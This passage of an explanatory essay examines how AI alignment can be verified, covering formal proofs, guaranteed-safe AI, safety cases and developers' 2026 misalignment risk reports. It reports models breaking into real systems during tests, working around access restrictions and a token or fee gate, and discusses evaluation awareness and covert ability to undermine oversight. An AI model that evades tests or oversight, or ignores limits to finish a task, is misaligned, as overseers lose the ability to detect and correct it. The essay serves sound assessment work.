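The proof scales rewards from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. In every state in between, the robot can stay put or take a gamble that leads to the human's best or worst state. The tester sets the odds using a margin $m=\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. In the first environment, each gamble's chance of reaching the best state is $m$ below the human's value for the current state, and in the second it is $m$ above. The robot passes if it always stays put in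 the first environment and always gambles in the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, so the margin is 0.01. In a state that the human values at 0.6, the gamble wins 59% of the time in the first environment and 61% in the second. A robot that refuses the first gamble and takes the second must value the state at between 0.59 and 0.61. (The proof also shows that a robot that passes agrees with the human about the best and worst states.)

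If the two reward functions differ by at most $m$ in every state, the total rewards they give any policy differ by at most $m/(1-\gamma)$, or $\varepsilon/2$. Because this bound holds for every policy, the total reward the human gets from the robot's choice is at most twice that, or $\varepsilon$, below what the best policy would give.

Amin and Singh's procedure uses the same kind of gamble but needs more experiments, because the experimenter has to discover the agent's values. Here the tester already knows what the values should be and only has to check them.

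The proof assumes that the tester can build any environment, including one in which the robot can gamble on reaching the best possible state, and can read the robot's whole policy, meaning what it would do in every state. The proof also divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, so it implicitly excludes a robot that is indifferent between all states. Such a robot could pass both tests and then do anything. The margin shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1, so any fixed margin covers only environments whose discount factor stays below some limit.

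None of this contradicts Santos-Grueiro's theorem, because the proofs assume that the robot has a single reward function over the states. That assumption excludes, before the test begins, any robot that pursues one goal in the two test environments and another everywhere else.

### When the tester can only watch

A tester who can only observe a robot's actions can never verify exact alignment, even in a small environment. Brown and colleagues prove this with a robot that moves at random. If one of four moves is right, the robot will choose it ten times in a row about once in a million attempts. However many moves the tester observes, some chance remains that a misaligned robot made them all, so the tester can become highly confident but not certain. If the tester could read the probability of every action in every state, exact verification would be possible in a finite environment.

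The difference also appeared in experiments on random grids. Tests based on the robot's weights or its preferences between routes never passed a misaligned robot, but tests based on what it would do in a few carefully chosen squares sometimes did.

A driving simulator was a harder case because the tester had to infer the human's reward function from stated preferences. With a simulated human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions the simulated human had answered. Accuracy here is how often the short test gave the same result as a much longer list of questions, so it doesn't prove that the driving was good. In a pilot study with real preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The participants were the researchers themselves, who counted a reward function as aligned if the driving it produced looked reasonable,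 a procedure they call "unjustified".

### Proving what a network will output

Formal verification of a neural network starts from its parameters instead of its answers. The user specifies a bounded set of inputs and a property the outputs must have, and a program tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set.

For example, an invented controller reads the distance $d$ to an obstacle in metres, and brakes if this quantity is positive:

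$$3\max(0,\,2-d)-\max(0,\,d)$$

For distances from 0 to 1 metre, the first maximum is between 1 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1. The result is at least $3\times1-1=2$, so the controller brakes at every distance in that range. If it had an exception at 0.7316 metres, which random tests would almost certainly miss, the proof would fail. But the proof doesn't rule out an exception at 1.5 metres.

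In larger networks, simple bounds like these become too loose to prove anything, because they don't account for quantities that rise and fall together. A verifier can tighten them by splitting the input range into smaller pieces, but halving the range of each of 1,000 inputs produces $2^{1000}$ pieces. Better tools avoid much of this work, and an annual competition compares them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks.

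In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library says that even a language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for the tools to verify usefully. The speaker also argues that proofs are irrelevant if they treat a network's numbers as exact, since computers round them. That seems too strong for proofs with wide margins, such as the controller's, whose margin of 2 is larger than any plausible rounding error. The objection may still hold for a large network, which rounds an enormous number of times and may have thin margins.

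One way around the size problem is to move part of what a network has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this among its research directions and illustrates its limits with the example of a physicist, who could typically program a method she had discovered for steering a rocket, but not the method by which she recognises her mother.

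### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation of how a network works can make a proof of its performance much shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on very small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers. Running such a network on every possible input would prove how accurate it is. There are nearly 17 million inputs for four numbers from 0 to 63, but about $10^{36}$ for 20 numbers.

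Researchers who know how the network finds the largest number can reason about many inputs at once. In the method described in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they write a verifier program that takes the network's parameters and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance over a given distribution. If the explanation is poor, the bound still holds but is too low to be useful. The 2024 experiments gave preliminary evidence that better understanding leads to shorter proofs.

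This method partly supplies the premise that the suppression experiments left open, that nothing else in the network takes over. It does this by using a bound that allows for the worst the unexplained parts could do, which also makes the method hard to extend. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 100 unexplained effects can each shift the network's score by 0.01 in either direction. If the directions were random, the effects would mostly cancel, leaving a total shift of about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, for a total shift of 1. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies the build-up of such errors as a key obstacle and suggests settling for guarantees about typical cases. Those guarantees could miss a hidden switch, which is not a typical case, so they would give up the advantage over testing that matters most here.

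Even a strict proof of this kind only bounds the failure rate on a specified distribution. If it guarantees 99% accuracy, a system that is misaligned only under certain conditions could still fail in the other 1% of cases.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

People usually care about what an AI system's outputs do in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that proving anything about these effects requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the outputs affect the system's surroundings. They propose combining a world model with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

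The difficulty varies a lot between tasks. For a system that translates programs from one language to another, the specification could be that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security flaws. A household robot needs a model of homes and the people in them. People are hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could allow a range of human behaviour, and that the proof should hold for all of it.

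The framework makes no assumption about how developers built the AI system or whether anyone understands it. In principle, a verifier could check a plan written by a scheming AI and approve it if it was safe. Such a guarantee therefore wouldn't confirm that the system is robustly aligned, but it would make the system's learned goal matter less.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most $\varepsilon$, a policy proven to meet its specification for $n$ steps will do so in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With a hypothetical error rate of one in 10,000 per step, this lower bound falls to 37% after 10,000 steps.

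Developers may also not know which world model is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) starts with a set of theories about the world, gives each a prior probability, and updates them by Bayes' rule. It proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the data will never push the true theory $i^*$ below $\delta$ times its prior. Whenever that holds:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid i^*)\ \le\ \max_i\frac{P(i\mid\text{data})\,P(\text{harm}\mid i)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}$$

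So an AI system can be cautious without knowing which theory is true, by refusing any action that is dangerous according to a sufficiently credible theory. But suppose, as an illustration, that $\delta$ is 1% and the true theory's prior was one in 1,000. To guarantee that the probability of harm is below 1%, every product in the numerator must be below one in ten million. If the true theory isn't in the set, there is no bound, so this method also has the problem of unlisted rivals, which here are theories about the world.

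### Where the proposals stood in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme under Dalrymple to test these ideas. The programme originally aimed to demonstrate frontier AI working under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what the AI does.

ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that it had dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple said general models were improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the new programme director, Ammann, writes that £18 million has moved to verification tools and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity.

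An American defence programme put formally verified software into real vehicles, including a helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise predicts that AI coding agents will make proofs affordable for much more infrastructure, but won't eliminate all risks. Most of this work concerns the software that AI systems write or run on. It could limit the damage a misaligned system does, but it won't show what goals the system is pursuing.

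### Have the proofs just moved the problem?

*Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that adding a world model and a specification only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 after engineers had used formal verification to check the lander's software for internal design errors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. The proof did not cover the other risks, such as a defective transistor or the landing itself.

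The same critique considers a proposal for DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make anything dangerous. It argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed something narrower, a machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. That is much more feasible, but the designers have to list the pathogens, and the proof doesn't cover any they haven't thought of.

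Specifications can also be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents. When programs translated rules from ordinary language into formal logic, the translations were mostly well formed but often changed the rules' meaning. A proof that an agent obeys a mistranslated rule gives false assurance. In one of the studies, blocking most individually unsafe actions still didn't reliably result in agents completing tasks safely.

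Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who relies on tests, because an assumption is easier to criticise once it is written down, though writing it down doesn't make it true. Ammann accepts much of the critics' point when she writes that, as verification scales up, the trust base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

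Another objection is mathematical. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a limit on verification that no amount of computing power removes, which arises when a case contains more information than the formal system can capture. But a developer doesn't need a method that works for every possible system. Although no program can decide whether every other program will eventually stop, anyone can see that a program that counts to ten will. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objects to popular claims that an earlier result of this kind rules out safe design altogether.

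A proof of alignment rules out every misaligned goal that satisfies its assumptions, but it doesn't rule out goals that violate them. The maze with numbers had a similar limit, since refuting every listed rival still left the unlisted ones.

How much that matters depends on whether anyone can check the assumptions, or make them true.

| Proof | Assumption that excludes rivals | Can anyone check or enforce it? |
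|---|---|---|
| Preference questions on the island | The goal is a mix of known features, and the answers are truthful | Not by asking more questions |
| Two test environments | The robot has the same reward function everywhere | Only in part, by trying other environments |
| Bounds on a network's outputs | Inputs stay within the stated range | Yes, a filter can reject all others |
| Proof from an explanation | Cases come from the stated distribution | In part, by comparing it with real use |
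| Guaranteed-safe AI | The world model covers everything relevant to safety | In part, by watching for events it doesn't predict |

If engineers add a filter that applies the brakes whenever the distance reading is above 1 metre or missing, the proof about the invented controller covers everything the controller can do. They can then be nearly certain that it will always brake, without listing any rival goals. This confirms a property of its outputs, but a controller that always brakes drives poorly. For a large language model, the corresponding assumption would be that its goal doesn't depend on whether it is being tested. An assessor who could establish that would already have solved most of the problem of confirming alignment.

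## Combining the evidence and wording the verdict

An assessor may end up with tests that the system passed, several rival explanations ruled out, an audit that found no problems, and partial evidence from inside the network. Whoever decides on deployment needs a single judgement based on all this evidence, and needs to know what could make that judgement wrong.

In safety-critical industries, the usual document for this purpose is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Evidence supports narrower claims, which together support a main claim. A developer could argue that a system is safe because it can't do anything irreversible without a person's approval, whatever its goal is, so the main claim needn't be that the system is robustly aligned.

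### Counting doubts

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein note in *Eliminative Induction* that there is no agreed way to tell how much confidence such an argument justifies. They propose listing the reasons for doubting the argument and removing as many as possible. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) treats confidence as "absence of doubt".

The reasons for doubt are called defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts them by what they attack. The examples here come from the maze agent that should seek doors:

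| Defeater | What it attacks | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The agent seeks red things | A maze with a blue door and a red ball |
| Undermining | The evidence | The scoring program counts some failures as successes | Planting known failures to see if the program catches them |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The test mazes all resembled the training mazes | Tests in mazes drawn from real use |

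Rival goals are rebutting defeaters. A list of only rival goals omits the other two kinds of defeater, and a faulty grader can invalidate the evidence against every rival at once.

If an assessor lists 20 doubts and removes 17, the result is written 17|20 and called a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that this means "17 out of 20", not a probability of 0.85.

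The count needs no prior probabilities, and it directs attention to the three doubts that remain. But it treats all doubts as equal, although one of the three might matter more than the other 19 put together. It also depends on how finely the assessor divides the doubts. Splitting "the agent seeks some colour" into ten doubts, one for each colour, and refuting them all turns 17|20 into 26|29 without adding any knowledge. Worse, a careless assessor who thinks of only three doubts and removes them gets a perfect 3|3, while a careful one who discovers a new problem lowers the score from 17|20 to 17|21.

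A probability avoids these faults, since splitting a rival hypothesis into ten divides its prior among the ten. But someone has to supply the priors, and for learned goals there is rarely much to base them on. A single number also doesn't show where the doubt comes from. Two systems could each have a 95% probability of robust alignment, with the remaining 5% due in one case to an inexpensive test that nobody has run, and in the other to a rival that no available test can refute. An assessor should therefore report both the probability and the open doubts.

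### Assurance 2.0 and the doubt that won't go away

Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, combines the two approaches. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe its aim as "indefeasible confidence", meaning confidence that the claim is true and that no overlooked doubt would overturn it. The assessor first builds a positive argument and estimates how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim, for instance with a likelihood ratio, then searches for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares the search for defeaters to an engineer's search for hazards, and recommends measuring the support partly to counter confirmation bias.

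The assessor then has to refute each defeater, change the argument to deal with it, or accept it openly as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to AI and states that while a defeater is unresolved, the claim it affects and every claim above it, up to the top-level claim, have no support. Any probability attached to those claims is meaningless until the defeater is resolved.

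Under this rule, a score of 17|20 means the case is unfinished. That seems right if another week's work could settle the remaining doubts. It is more awkward for conditional rivals that no available test can refute, such as "the system behaves well until it controls a power grid". Someone must either explicitly accept that doubt or narrow the claim to systems that don't control a power grid. Narrowing the claim is usually better if the developer can enforce the restriction. Accepting the doubt is reasonable only if it is small enough given the possible harm, and the assessor still needs a probability to judge that.

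### An invented case, worked through

Before any testing, an assessor gives a system a 0.5 probability of being robustly aligned within a stated tolerance. The listed rivals together get 0.45, and one conditional rival gets 0.05. This example leaves out unlisted rivals for now to keep the arithmetic short. The evidence favours robust alignment by 200 to 1 over the listed rivals, but by only 2 to 1 over the conditional one. A clean audit alone could supply that 2 to 1 if the auditor would detect such a rival half the time and never raises false alarms. An experiment that suppressed signs of testing could also supply it.

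| Hypothesis | Probability before | Relative probability of the evidence | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustly aligned | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50000 | 0.948 |
| Listed rivals | 0.45 | 1/200 | 0.00225 | 0.004 |
| Conditional rival | 0.05 | 1/2 | 0.02500 | 0.047 |

Robust alignment rises to about 0.95. The conditional rival started with a tenth of the doubt and now has 92% of it.

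A developer might be tempted to quote the ratio of 200 to 1, but the odds of robust alignment have only gone from 1 to 1 to about 18 to 1. The ratio against all the rivals together depends on how probable each was:

$$\frac{0.5}{0.45/200+0.05/2}\approx 18$$

The conditional rival contributes most of the denominator, so the weakest comparison nearly determines the result.

The table also shows that the next month would be better spent gathering evidence about the conditional rival than running more tests of the listed rivals. If more tests strengthen the evidence against the listed rivals from 200:1 to 20,000:1, the probability of robust alignment rises from 0.948 to 0.952. It rises from 0.948 to 0.991 if the evidence against the conditional rival improves from 2:1 to 20:1.

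Other people may start from a different prior for the conditional rival, or doubt that the evidence against it is worth even 2 to 1. The next table gives the probability of robust alignment for several combinations of these two values. The prior for robust alignment stays at 0.5, and the listed rivals get whatever is left.

| Prior for the conditional rival | No evidence against it | 2 to 1 against it | 20 to 1 against it |
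|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97.6% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| 0.05 | 90.5% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| 0.20 | 71.3% | 83.1% | 97.8% |

Unlisted rivals can also lower the probability of robust alignment. If the first assessor moves just 0.02 of the prior from the listed rivals to unlisted ones, and those predict the evidence as well as robust alignment does, the result drops from 95% to 91%. The 95% is therefore conditional on a complete list, and a verdict that omits this condition is overstated.

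### When separate tests share a blind spot

To get a ratio like 200 to 1, an assessor usually multiplies the ratios of several tests. This is valid only if the tests are independent under each hypothesis. In general, for two clean results $E_1$ and $E_2$ and a rival $R$:

$$P(E_1\text{ and }E_2\mid R)=P(E_1\mid R)\,P(E_2\mid E_1,R)$$

The last term is the probability that a rival gets past the second test *given that it got past the first*. It may be close to 1 even if the second test usually catches rivals. *Assurance 2.0* allows for this by using conditional probabilities for evidence that isn't independent.

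For example, suppose three methods each miss 20% of hidden goals and never raise a false alarm (these figures are invented). If their misses are independent, all three miss a hidden goal 0.8% of the time, so three clean results are 125 times as likely without a hidden goal as with one. Now suppose one hidden goal in ten is invisible to every method, and misses on the rest are independent. Each method can still miss 20% overall, but all three now miss a hidden goal about 10.1% of the time, and the ratio falls from 125 to about 10. More methods with the same blind spot can't raise it above 10.

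Evaluation awareness could produce such a blind spot. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's concern that models may be better than researchers believe at recognising evaluations, which would weaken behavioural tests, and at understanding how Anthropic oversees them, which would weaken the case for monitoring. A safety case that treats tests and monitoring as two independent barriers could then lose both for the same reason.

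Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how hard it is to judge a search from its own results. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The scan relied on an AI agent to find relevant transcripts, and it missed a set that included a fourth case. Anthropic found that set in August while assembling material for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

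Finding four out of four is encouraging, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. All four incidents came from evaluations built by the same partner and had the same kind of misconfiguration, so they are closer to one trial than to four. Claude did the reviewing, so it may also have shared a blind spot with the models under review.

Assessors can measure how much their methods' blind spots overlap by running every method on the same set of planted goals and counting the goals that all of them miss. This count can't be calculated from each method's detection rate alone. Since planted goals may not reveal the blind spot that matters, the methods should also differ in their data, their assumptions and the people or models that carry them out.

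### What developers claimed in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 verdicts on misalignment concern the risk of catastrophic harm. An imperfectly aligned system could still pose a low risk because it lacks the ability to do much damage or because people would stop it in time. Each verdict is therefore a judgement about how likely such harm is, given both the system and its safeguards, rather than a universal claim about the goal the system has learned.

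For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* put the risk at very low but not negligible. The argument had three main parts: expectations based on earlier models and on training, the results of the alignment assessment, and the model's inability to undermine that assessment. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) used much the same structure. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clearly represented but said more analysis would help in places. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

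In July, Anthropic argued for Claude Opus 5 largely by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low. It said Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. An argument like this can be sound, but any mistakes in the earlier assessment carry over to the new one.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then made a much more detailed argument, with eight main claims. The argument is mostly eliminative, dividing misalignment into kinds and giving reasons to think each one is unlikely, unlikely to do much harm, or likely to be caught. Anthropic claims that unknown severe *pervasive* misalignment, which would show up across many situations, is "very unlikely". For unknown severe *context-dependent* misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that some forms may be harder to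 find and more harmful than expected. Pervasive misalignment corresponds to the listed rivals in the invented case, and context-dependent misalignment to the conditional rival.

Much of the argument depends on the first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Several later claims rest on the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that there is little of it, which works only if a misaligned model would have been detected. If the first claim is false, all of these later claims fail. Anthropic lists this possibility first among the report's limitations.

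Another claim, that "threat modeling is sufficient", covers harm by any route other than the eight the report considers. It therefore serves as an estimate for unlisted alternatives, and it is hard to support except by a diligent search. Anthropic recently had reason for caution about such claims, though in a different field. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the February edition left out the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

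The rating for misalignment also moved from very low to low. Anthropic attributed this to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), it blamed those incidents on poor operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Nobody can now reasonably claim that the models involved do what Anthropic intends in every environment. Whether they departed from the base objective depends on what training had rewarded. Such incidents can be compatible with a claim of low catastrophic risk, but Anthropic was right to lower its confidence in that claim.

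Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic wrote that its overall assessment of misalignment risk "remains" low, as set out in the August report. But that report covers the situation only up to 15 July, before Opus 5.5 came out. *Assurance 2.0* gives nearly the same situation, evidence from a previous version of the system, as an example of an undercutting defeater. The new card does include tests of Opus 5.5 itself, which found its AI research abilities at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1. So the verdict may well be right, but it rests partly on the assumption that the new model resembles the old ones in the ways that affect misalignment risk.

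Anthropic has also made a narrower claim that explicitly rules out an alternative. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes the company as "fairly confident" that Mythos Preview's misbehaviour came from trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, rather than from "any unrelated hidden goal". Examining the incidents closely can support this claim, but it gives little evidence about whether the model has a hidden goal that played no part in them.

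eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run to strengthen safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. One confirmed failure is enough to justify a pause, even if nobody knows its cause or how often it would recur. Resuming the run requires a positive argument that the new safeguards would contain the next failure.

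| Statement | Kind of claim | Main support | Largest open doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5's misalignment risk is low | Probability, reached mainly by elimination | The August report, plus tests of the new model | Covert capabilities and context-dependent misalignment |
| Mythos Preview's misbehaviour was not due to a hidden goal | Eliminative | Examination of the incidents | Hidden goals that caused no incident |
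| The wider scan found no further severe break-ins | Statistical, about past transcripts | 481 million transcripts | Cases the scan can't recognise |
| OpenAI should pause a training run | A failure exists | One model's actions in testing | None that matters for pausing |

### What outside reviewers could check

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument on METR's behalf. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi sums up METR's position: it questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

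Reviewers who see only the developer's document can find undercutting defeaters, because gaps in the reasoning are visible there. They can rarely find undermining defeaters, because they would need access to the transcripts and graders. METR had much greater access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review concerns the automation of research, so it is not further evidence about alignment.

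In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more misbehaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and said they had minimal real-world impact. They don't refute a rating of low catastrophic risk, but they add to the evidence that these models sometimes ignore limits to finish a task. If the next report still rates the risk as "low", it should explain why that tendency won't become catastrophic as the models improve.

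A rating of "low" is also hard to check, because outsiders can't tell what result would contradict it. Even a rough range, such as between one in 1,000 and one in 100 over the next year (invented figures), would let readers compare it with their own estimates and notice when it changes.

### Sample verdicts

For the invented case with three hypotheses, "extensive testing confirms that the system is robustly aligned" says too much. It suggests certainty, and it hides the one rival that the tests hardly touched. "No test can prove alignment, so the question remains open" says too little, because it throws away 200 to 1 evidence against goals that had a combined probability of 45%. A better verdict would be:

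> The assessor puts the probability that this version is robustly aligned, within the stated tolerance, at about 95%, up from 50% before testing. This assumes the list of rival explanations is complete. A 2% allowance for missing ones would lower the probability to 91%. Over nine tenths of the remaining doubt from the listed rivals concerns a goal that would change if the system gained control of critical infrastructure. The evidence against that goal is only 2 to 1, so this verdict does not support giving the system such control.

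When a claim concerns only a failure rate, the verdict needn't mention goals. For a hypothetical invoice sorter, the verdict could read: "Checkers found no errors in 30,000 randomly drawn invoices. At 95% confidence, the system misfiles fewer than one in 10,000, provided that the mix of invoices stays the same and the checkers caught every error."

When evaluators reach a verdict by ruling out alternatives, they should state which alternatives they ruled out. For the maze with the blue door and the red ball, they should write "the agent does not simply seek red things" rather than "the agent seeks doors".

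When a system fails a test, the verdict should state the behaviour separately from its cause: "The system bypassed an access limit in nine of ten repeated runs, so it does not reliably respect access limits. The testers have not established whether it pursues a wrong goal or misunderstood the limit." A developer can then act on the behaviour immediately and investigate the cause later.

The assessor should also state what would cancel each verdict. In the invented case, that would include a new version of the system, a new tool that gives it more control, or the discovery that it can recognise the tests. Any of these could change the 2 to 1 ratio, so the assessor would have to redo the calculation before anyone relied on the 95% again.
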